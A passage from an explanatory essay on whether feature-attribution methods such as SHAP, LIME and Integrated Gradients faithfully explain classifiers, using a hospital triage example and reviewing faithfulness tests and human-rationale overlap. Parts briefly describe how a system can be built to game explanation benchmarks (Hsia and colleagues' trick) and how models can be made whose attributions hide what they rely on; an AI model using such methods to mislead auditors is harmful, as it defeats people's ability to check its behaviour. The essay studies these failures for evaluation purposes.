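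Averaging differently would not fix the ranking. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same scores. Using the first row as a single baseline gives feature 1 a score of 2 and feature 2 a score of 4, which is still the wrong order. The problem also occurs without strange outputs such as −5. If the outputs were the probabilities 0.15, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75, and any change in probability counted as a different output, feature 1 would score 0 and feature 2 would score 0.10.

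Such cases also occur in larger models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a classifier with yes-or-no features in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues extended the results to models with continuous outputs, including smooth ones whose output never jumps when the input changes slightly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review this work and give a decision tree with three features, where the only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5.

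### How often the ranking is wrong

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, measured how common these misrankings are by checking all 65,536 possible rules for four yes-or-no features. For 61.7% of the rules, at least one of the 16 possible inputs gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring the sign. The rate for individual predictions was lower, with misrankings in about 10% of the roughly one million combinations of a rule and an input.

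They also trained decision trees on six public datasets and calculated exact Shapley values for every possible input.

| Dataset | Features | Possible inputs | Inputs with an irrelevant feature above a relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% |

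None of these trees gave a relevant feature a score of exactly zero, so the complete cancellation in the two-feature example may be unusual. Misrankings were common in most of the datasets, but the rates varied too much to give a typical figure. The rates also assume that every combination of values is equally likely, which would be unrealistic for patients. A language model that reads whole notes is far more complicated than these trees, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often SHAP would misrank the words in those notes.

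The same study compared exact Shapley values with the estimates from the standard SHAP software. The software put the features in the correct order for only 3.5% of the 3,200 inputs, although even one swapped pair counted as a failure. For about 30% of the inputs, more than eight pairs were in the wrong order. Users of the software may therefore face estimation errors in addition to the problems with the exact scores.

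### Is SHAP answering a different question?

Someone defending SHAP could reply that none of these scores is a mistake. A SHAP score is a feature's average contribution to the expected output as the features become known in random order. In the two-feature example, learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 2. A feature is relevant, by contrast, if it helps to guarantee the answer for one particular input. Shapley's rule guarantees a score of zero only for features that never change the expected output, whichever other features are known, and feature 2 does change it when feature 1 is unknown.

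The reply is correct about the mathematics, and relevance has weaknesses of its own as a standard. A sufficient set has to guarantee the answer for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that no patient would have. Relevance also has no degrees, so a word that could change the answer only in one implausible note counts as relevant, just as the main symptom does.

However, accepting the reply means giving up the hospital's second premise. The staff want to know what drove the output for this patient, and an average contribution can depend heavily on patients who differ from this one in the features that matter. The literature has encouraged the staff's reading. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature with no influence on the prediction will be assigned a contribution of zero. In the two-feature example, this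 is true only if "the prediction" includes predictions for other inputs.

### Repairing the scores with another value function

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function. The new function gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so it always scores 0. In the two-feature example, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

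For a large model, checking every combination of values for the features outside a set would take far too long, so the program nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs. A set passes if the model gives the same answer for the input being explained and for every sampled input that has the same values for the features in the set.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a table of flower measurements with four features, but only 0.05 on one with 85 features and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They take the low figures as evidence that SHAP's rankings are misleading. But the two programs compute different quantities, so some difference was inevitable. Each digit image has 784 pixels and the samples averaged about 2,900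 images, so the values of a few pixels might be enough to rule out every sampled image that the model classifies differently, but not every such image outside the sample.

The repaired scores have limits even when they are computed exactly. They are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the answer. They also can't distinguish the AND classifier from the sound OR classifier. When a note contains both words, either word is sufficient by itself under OR, while AND requires both. Shapley's formula gives each word 0.5 in both cases.

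### When two methods disagree

Most hospitals could not check a classifier against a complete list of sufficient sets, but they could more easily run a second attribution method and compare the results. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, made this comparison for a language model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. The model was 83% accurate on a test set of 48 transcripts of people describing a picture, half of them from people with dementia.

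The researchers mainly used Integrated Gradients, and they ran SHAP on the same transcripts to see whether the patterns depended on the method. The SHAP analysis covered only one of the model's five training runs, and they treated it as a sensitivity check, not as a second test of faithfulness. Many of the words that scored high under Integrated Gradients came from the picture-description task or the transcribers' conventions and had no clear connection with dementia.

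Two methods can disagree without either being faulty. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's rates of change as the whole transcript moves gradually from a reference input to the real one, whereas SHAP hides groups of words and records the output. On Delaunay's stroke note, the top word was "slurred" for KernelSHAP, "droop" for LIME and "minutes" for leave-one-out. Each result could be correct for what its method measures.

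Someone who runs several methods might show only the most convincing result. If the staff reject "minutes" and keep "slurred" because it looks medical, the highlighted word will be plausible whether or not the model is sound. They can avoid this by choosing a method that fits their question before they see any scores and reporting the results of every method they ran.

### When two methods agree

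Researchers sometimes run both SHAP and LIME and treat agreement between them as support for the model's reasoning. Both methods remove or replace parts of the input and run the model on the altered versions. LIME and the KernelSHAP version of SHAP then fit a weighted sum to the outputs. The two methods weight the altered inputs differently, so agreement suggests that the result does not depend on those weights or on an unlucky sample. But if the altered inputs are misleading, both methods can be wrong in the same way.

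This happens with the note that says "no droop". The classifier handles the negation correctly, but SHAP gives "droop" a score of +0.45. LIME, with the same weights as in the OR and AND example, gives it +0.18. Because both scores are positive, a nurse might take the agreement as confirmation that the classifier had missed the word "no".

Comparing SHAP with Integrated Gradients is a better check in this respect, because Integrated Gradients doesn't delete words. However, both methods are complete and linear, and in the models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct for their proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same score. The same is true in the temperature example, where completeness alone determined the scores. Perfect agreement between two such methods would not show whether the model's output rises or falls with temperature.

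At most, agreement supports the premise that the attribution is faithful, and even the crude rule "droop means immediate" can have a faithful attribution.

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Attributions can also differ because the models differ. Suppose again that "R1" and "unresponsive" always appear together in the notes. One training run might produce a classifier that relies only on "R1", and another might produce one that relies only on "unresponsive". The two give the same answer on every such note, so their accuracy is identical. SHAP with marginal averages correctly attributes the first classifier's output entirely to "R1" and the second's entirely to "unresponsive".

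Two trained models with the same accuracy can give different answers to the same inputs. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained three related models five times each and compared each model's 240 decisions on the test transcripts. Two of the models were each right 194 times but disagreed in 14 cases. The third was right 199 times and disagreed with both of the others in 37 cases. Models that classify the same people differently cannot all follow the same rule, so faithful attributions should differ between them.

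The reverse inference is less safe, because a difference between two attributions may come from how the models handle patients quite unlike the one being explained. In the temperature table, the first and fourth models treat patients near 38 °C identically but have scores of 0 and 0.40.

An attribution that looks right for one trained model is therefore poor evidence about the next version. Even if the supplier retrains the classifier and reports the same accuracy, the new version may rely on different words, so the hospital would need to examine it again. Developers can also deliberately build models whose attributions hide what they rely on, so a hospital has particular reason to run its own tests when the attributions come from the company selling the model.

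## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

A hospital can test an attribution by changing the text, the training data or the model itself, and checking whether the results match what the attribution scores imply. It has to test indirectly because there is no list of what really drove the classifier's output. Researchers have developed several such tests, but a bad explanation can pass any of them.

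### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping only those words

Suppose a classifier gives "immediate" a probability of 0.90 for the note "Facial droop since noon, wears reading glasses", and an attribution ranks "facial" and "droop" highest. Deleting those two words lowers the probability to 0.30, while keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.80.

DeYoung and colleagues turned these two experiments into scores. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted answer for the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

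- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r) = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the highlighted words lowered the answer's probability. For sufficiency, a low score is better, since it means the highlighted words almost support the answer by themselves, though some later papers reverse the sign. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly explain its answer.

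An attribution scores every word, so evaluators have to decide how many count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Highlighting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and usually a high comprehensiveness score too, so a fair comparison needs explanations of the same length.

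A sufficiency score also needs a random baseline, because typical scores differ between datasets. On e-SNLI, whose texts average 16 tokens, DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME had an average sufficiency of 0.389, better than the 0.487 for a random ordering of the tokens. On film reviews, which average 774 tokens, a random ordering scored 0.330, so a score of 0.389 there would have been worse than chance.

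### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers can plot a curve instead of choosing a fixed number of words to remove. In a deletion test, they remove words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring word, and record the predicted probability after each step. An early drop counts in favor of the attribution. In an insertion test, they start from an empty text (or a blurred image) and restore the words (or pixels) in the same order, so an early rise counts in its favor. They usually summarize each curve by its average height or the area under it.

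Both tests can give misleading results when evidence overlaps. The OR classifier, for example, returns 0.95 if a note contains either "droop" or "slurred", and 0.05 otherwise. The table compares two rankings of the words in a four-word note by their average probability over all five points on each curve.

| Ranking | Deletion average (lower is better) | Insertion average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
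| droop, slurred, glasses, allergies | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| droop, glasses, allergies, slurred | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The second ranking puts a sign of stroke below the reading glasses, but it gets the same insertion score as the first because "droop" alone is enough to produce the answer. The deletion test does distinguish the two rankings. If the classifier instead needed both words, deleting "droop" would lower the probability immediately under either ranking, and only the insertion test would distinguish them.

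Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when two features overlap, the first one removed looks useless, as it does under leave-one-out.

### Checking the size of the scores

Curves depend only on the order of the words. An attribution that gives two words 0.46 and 0.45 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.90 and 0.01. Infidelity, a measure that Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison of faithfulness tests, also takes the sizes into account. For deleted words, it is

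infidelity = E[ (sum of the scores of the deleted words − actual drop in probability)² ]

where E is the average over whichever deletions the researcher chooses. A score of 0 means that the attribution predicted every drop exactly.

For the classifier that needs only one sign of stroke, SHAP gives "droop" and "slurred" 0.45 each, while leave-one-out gives both words 0. The actual and predicted drops are:

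| Deleted | Actual drop | Predicted by SHAP | Predicted by leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| droop | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| slurred | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

If all three deletions count equally, infidelity is 0.135 for SHAP and 0.27 for leave-one-out, so SHAP scores better. If the researcher deletes only one word at a time, infidelity is about 0.20 for SHAP and 0 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out then gets a perfect score, even though its attribution suggests that the classifier ignores both signs of stroke.

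No pair of scores could have zero error on all three deletions, because both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 0.90. The best possible pair is 0.30 each, which has an infidelity of 0.09. Some of the error comes from summarising this rule as a sum, and a better method of computing the scores could not remove that part.

### When the altered text is unlike the training data

All these tests run the model on texts with words missing. If its score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have relied on the missing words, or it may behave erratically on broken sentences, which were absent from its training data.

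*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in images. The researchers trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, that classified 76.68% of new photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, and most of the fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

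Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a developer could exploit the problem. They trained an extra program to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words or lacked them. For complete texts, their system returned the original classifier's output, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. It gave the original answer a probability of 0 when the highlighted words were missing and 1 when only those words were present.

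On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen highlights scored higher with the trick than LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention did without it. Ordinary developers don't build such systems, but the experiment shows how much the scores depend on behaviour that normal training doesn't control.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, the easiest of which is to delete random words as well and compare the two drops. In Delaunay's experiment with Tev1-0.8B, the drop was more than three times as large for the top-ranked words as for random ones, so broken text alone probably doesn't explain it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because removing a sentence's main noun breaks it in a different way from removing "the".

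Another option is to fill each gap with words that fit the rest of the text. This makes the altered texts more natural, but it can give credit to words the model ignores, as conditional averaging did with "unresponsive".

A third approach is to make missing words a normal part of training. Hsia and colleagues describe a proposal by Hase and colleagues to add randomly masked copies of each text to the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used masking throughout the training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They replaced a random share of the tokens in each training text with a placeholder, and the model learned to restore the original tokens. The model therefore learned that the placeholder means there is no information at that position.

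Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, is that the model was trained on inputs with such changes. Researchers can provide validity by masking inputs during training, but they still have to measure agreement, which they can do with infidelity. A low infidelity value does not establish validity. Masked training also can't help a hospital that has already bought a classifier trained without masking, since retraining would produce a different classifier.

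Researchers can also test highlights with a separate evaluator model. One such model, EVAL-X, is trained on randomly masked texts, and the test measures how accurately it recovers the correct label from the highlighted words. Its designers wanted to catch highlights that only encode the answer, such as a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. However, Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible scores with two simple encoding schemes.

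### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires more computation, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed attributions for every image in the training and test sets, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. They did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time. A steep fall in accuracy means that the attribution found pixels whose information the new networks could not get elsewhere.

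They first tried the method on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the features backwards. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

Several popular methods did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every level of removal on all three collections of real photographs. These were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than random.

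However, ROAR can reject a correct attribution. When "R1" and "unresponsive" always appear together, a faithful attribution for the classifier that uses only "R1" assigns all the importance to that code. If researchers delete the code from every note and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use "unresponsive" instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate "R1" as unimportant, although the original classifier used nothing else. Zhou and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

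ROAR is also a broader test than the hospital needs. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that it concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to a particular prediction.

A bad attribution can also get a good ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before using them to remove pixels. The blurring program had no access to the model or the images, so it could not add information about how the model worked. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce some of ROAR's problems.

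The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches, which can't be inferred from neighbouring pixels. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from photographs of birds without using the model to choose them. Retrained networks were still 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. This effect may have contributed to Hooker and colleagues' results, since they observed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

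### Planting a known cue in the training data

Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which they knew what a successful model had to use. They started with photographs of two easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered every photograph in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of the image or changing its brightness. A network could do better than guessing only by using the alteration.

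They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them were more than 95% accurate. Since these networks had to rely almost entirely on the altered region, nearly all the credit should have fallen there. Zhou and colleagues measured its share as

share = Σ |score| inside the region / Σ |score| over the whole image

None of the five attribution methods tested consistently assigned nearly 100% of the attribution to the altered region. SHAP did best, assigning an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores. Its performance depended heavily on the type of alteration. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although its absence was just as good a reason to choose the other class.

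SHAP looked better in Delaunay's experiment with planted words, where KernelSHAP found nearly all the trigger words under most rules. The figures are not directly comparable, because Delaunay checked only the top-ranked words, while Zhou and colleagues counted the credit given to every pixel. Finding code words in a question is also weak evidence that a method would find a subtler cue in another kind of data.

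An explanation can pass a planted-cue test without depending on the model. For instance, a program that highlights sharp edges would highlight many watermarks. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest also adding a feature unrelated to the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images, and checking that the explanation gives it little weight once the network is accurate.

### Randomising the model's weights

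In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that an explanation of a model should change when the model changes. They tested this on saliency maps, which are attributions for images, drawn as heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones and computed the map again. In some trials they randomised all the weights, either at once or layer by layer, and in others only a single layer.

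A faithful attribution should depend on the model's weights. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" illustrates this with the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient method gives the two features the scores w₁ and w₂, so new weights produce new scores. If a method's map of a real network barely changes when the network's weights are randomized, the map can't contain much information about what the network learned. The paper also compares the maps for a network trained on the correct labels with those for one trained on shuffled labels.

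*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. Most methods produced similar maps for a picture of a handwritten zero whether the network had learned from correct or random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Whether a method passed depended partly on how the researchers compared the maps, because some numerical measures showed differences between maps that looked almost the same.

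Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map may highlight that object whether the network is trained or random. The study therefore used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps for the trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from the maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

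If an attribution passes a test of whether it changes when the model's weights change, that is not strong evidence that it is faithful. Reversing the sign of every score in a perfectly faithful attribution would make it wrong about the direction of every effect, but it would still change whenever the weights change, so it would pass.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend comparing an interpretability method's results with those it gives on a random network, much as a medical trial compares a drug with a placebo. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which standard analysis of brain scans produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They call ruling out such false findings "a very low bar".

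The test could still be useful to a hospital. Suppose a supplier sold the "R1" classifier together with the program that imitates nurses' underlining. If the hospital randomised the classifier's weights, the answers would become useless but the highlights would stay the same, showing that the highlights don't come from the classifier. However, the supplier would have to give the hospital access to the weights.

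### When the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues proved that standard tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, and dividing its outputs by 20 turns them into probabilities. The model returns 1.00 when all four features are present, and the following values when some are missing:

| Missing one feature | Probability | Only two present | Probability |
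|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 and 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1 and 4 | 0.25 |

They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scoring features as the highlighted set and removing one feature at a time to compute infidelity.

| Attribution, features 1 to 4 | Highlighted | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
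|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B: 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C: 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution does best on a different test. A correctly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its two highlighted features produce a probability of only 0.05 by themselves. B highlights the pair that comes closest to supporting the answer alone, and C highlights the pair whose removal lowers the probability most. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so unusual model behavior does not explain the conflict.

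The tests check different claims about the model, so averaging their results or looking for the most accurate test would not show which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever uses the explanation has to justify the test by its purpose.

They apply this argument to American lenders' credit-refusal notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons listed in these notices. Their procedure takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant, and divides it among factors such as credit history. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

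Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. This would also help applicants see where they fell short. One example in official guidance compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

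It is harder to settle how the notice should treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
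| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although one purpose of the notice is to help people find errors.

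Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If the penalty applied when either factor was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, and the notice would list neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values needs to explain why shares of the total should decide which reasons applicants see.

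The same applies to triage. An engineer who wants to know whether "ambulance" affects the answer should remove the word and run the classifier again. A nurse who wants to read only the highlighted words needs evidence that those words alone produce the same answer, so sufficiency is more relevant. In either case, the hospital should choose the test before seeing the results.

### Shortcuts can pass every test

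Even the right choice of test would leave the hospital's main question open. Suppose an attribution for the "R1" classifier, which returns 0.95 with the code and 0.05 without it, gives "R1" a score of 0.90 and every other word 0. For a note containing the code, the results are:

- Comprehensiveness is 0.90, the highest possible for this classifier, and sufficiency is 0.
- The deletion curve drops at the first step, and the insertion curve rises at the first step.
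- Infidelity is 0, whichever words the researcher deletes.
- Randomising the weights changes the scores.
- Retraining without "R1" lowers accuracy, unless other words supply the same information.

The attribution passes because it accurately shows that the classifier relies on the code. None of the formulas includes the patient's condition or any medical fact, so using the wrong evidence can't lower the score. In the planted-cue test, a method must highlight the shortcut to pass, and would fail if it highlighted the bird instead.

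A highlight on "R1" at least gives the staff a reason to investigate. A classifier that follows the rule "droop means immediate" can produce equally good results on a note about a stroke, while highlighting a word that a nurse would also have chosen. The staff could not tell from those results that the classifier would give the same answer to a note that reads "no facial droop".

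## Why agreement with human-highlighted words does not show how a model uses them

Even if the hospital has tested its attribution and trusts it, its argument still depends on two premises. The first is that the highlights fall on the words a competent person would mark. The second is that a model driven by those words uses them as that person would. Researchers can measure how well the highlights match the person's, but people often treat a good match as evidence for the second premise, which is a separate claim.

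### How researchers collect human rationales

A human rationale depends partly on the instructions annotators receive. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used two sets of marks on sentences from film reviews. For one set, about eight crowd workers rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, then marked the parts that supported their choice. Brandl and Eberle kept only the marks from workers who had chosen the correct label, and counted a word as marked if about half of those workers had picked it. For the other set, two native speakers with training in linguistics received the correct label and looked for words that supported it.

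Both procedures record which words justify a label, but not how a person arrived at it. The linguists did not have to decide on a label.

Annotators also disagree about which words matter. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) asked three crowd workers per text to highlight the words that made it a gender stereotype. Of the 1,371 texts with three usable sets of highlights, only 540 had any words that all three workers chose. Jeyaraj and Delany then compared the top words from four attribution methods with the words that at least two workers chose, and then with only those that all three chose.

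| Method | Overlap, at least two workers agreed | Overlap, all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.9% | 17.3% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| LIME | 32.4% | 23.9% |

SHAP fell from second place to last, although the classifier was the same. The stricter rule also left fewer texts to compare, so the change may be partly due to which texts remained. Still, a supplier could report either column as the method's agreement with people.

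Jeyaraj and Delany ignored the scores of stopwords, very common words that text-processing programs often discard. Standard stopword lists include "not" and "by", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Ignoring stopwords makes sense in a search for stereotyped vocabulary, but it also removes some of the best evidence of whether a model uses grammar.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a nurse marks five words in the stroke note: "sudden", "facial", "droop", "slurred" and "speech". Let H be this set and M the model's five highest-scoring words. Three common measures of overlap are:

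- F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of M that is in H) and recall (the share of H that is in M)
- the Jaccard index, |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either
- Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of all words on which the two sets agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance

KernelSHAP's top five contained three of the nurse's words, along with "ambulance" and "emergency". The note has 44 words, so the two sets agree on 40 of them: three that both include and 37 that both leave out. That gives pₒ = 0.91. Two random sets of five words would agree on 80% of the words, so kappa is 0.55. The same calculation for all three methods gives:

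| Method | Nurse's words in the top five | F1 | Jaccard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A figure such as 0.6 therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it and what score chance alone would give. Randomly chosen words would match 11% of the nurse's marks here, but about 30% in a film review where people marked 30% of the words. Brandl and Eberle prefer kappa to F1 because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

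All three measures treat the highlights as a set of words, so they don't capture word order, which word modifies which, or how the model combines them.

### The same words under two rules

An attribution shows how much each input contributed to the model's output, but not what operation the model performed on the inputs. In the earlier OR and AND example, two rules had the same SHAP scores, but leave-one-out could distinguish them. Leave-one-out fails too when the rules differ only in how they use word order.

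Suppose a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second:

- First sentence: On Friday the doctor paid the actor.
- Second sentence: The doctor paid the actor.

A model with the word-overlap rule answers "entailment" because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A model that reads correctly gives the same answer because the first sentence reports that payment. In this example, each model returns 0.95 for "entailment" when its condition holds and 0.05 otherwise. The table shows what happens when a program deletes words from the first sentence but not the second.

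| Words left in the first sentence | Word-overlap rule | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| doctor, paid, actor | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| any two of them | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| one or none | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If deleting "on", "Friday" or "the" makes no difference to either model, their outputs match for every possible deletion, so every method that works by deleting words must give both models the same scores. SHAP gives "doctor", "paid" and "actor" 0.30 each, and leave-one-out gives each of these words 0.90. The interaction terms and the results of every deletion test of faithfulness also match. Gradient-based methods might produce a different list for each model, but neither list would show which model read the sentence correctly.

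The models differ when the two nouns in the second sentence change places:

- First sentence: On Friday the doctor paid the actor.
- Second sentence: The actor paid the doctor.

The word-overlap model still answers "entailment", now wrongly, and SHAP again gives the three content words 0.30 each. The other model correctly answers "not entailment" with a probability of 0.95. Deleting words from the first sentence cannot make it mean that the actor paid the doctor, so this model's answer never changes and every word scores zero. Someone asked to justify the right answer would presumably mark "doctor", "paid" and "actor". The SHAP scores would therefore match the human marks perfectly for the model that is wrong and not at all for the model that is right.

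The same problem arises with clinical notes. In the Korean pediatric study by Choi and colleagues, the specialist marked a baby's age of 86 days and temperature of 38.2 degrees, and the model highlighted similar passages. Doctors take such a fever seriously largely because the patient is so young. A cruder model might have learned that ages given in days go with emergency treatment, and separately that fevers do. It could highlight the same passages and give the same answer for this baby, but it would be wrong about a healthy 86-day-old or a ten-year-old with a temperature of 38.2. No one could tell that from the highlights in the original note.

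### What the overlap figures in Delaunay's audit can support

Delaunay measured overlap on sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where he counted a word as marked if at least two of three annotators had highlighted it. If a pair had g marked words, he took the g highest-scoring words and calculated the share that were marked. On the triage notes, he checked how many of the top-scoring words fell inside the sentences with the planted clinical signs.

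The next table gives results for Tev1-0.8B, one of the two smallest models. The "fall" columns show comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after deleting the top words.

| Method | e-SNLI overlap | e-SNLI fall | Triage overlap | Triage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.551 | 0.433 |
| LIME | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.464 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.658 | 0.483 | 0.453 |
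| Random words | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.325 | 0.056 |

On e-SNLI, KernelSHAP's top words matched the human highlights at about 0.57, compared with 0.22 for random words. This agreement does not show that the model understands how sentences relate, because the same model got only 21% of the clause traps right in HANS, which is the same kind of task.

The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different inputs. HANS has no human highlights, and Delaunay left it out of this part of the audit. Nobody knows which words Tev1-0.8B relied on when it got HANS pairs wrong, and highlights of those words might have looked odd enough to raise suspicion. The model also got most of the HANS pairs that test word overlap right, and the doctor and actor example would belong to that group. The comparison shows only that close agreement with human highlights on one set of sentences did not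 guarantee sound behaviour on another.

Delaunay also scored overlap only where the model's answer was right. This is a natural choice, because annotators marked words to justify the correct label. But it leaves out the cases that matter most here, which are plausible explanations of wrong answers. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* calls these "misleading explanations". The word-overlap model in the doctor example would get a perfect score under this rule, because its mistake about who paid whom would be excluded.

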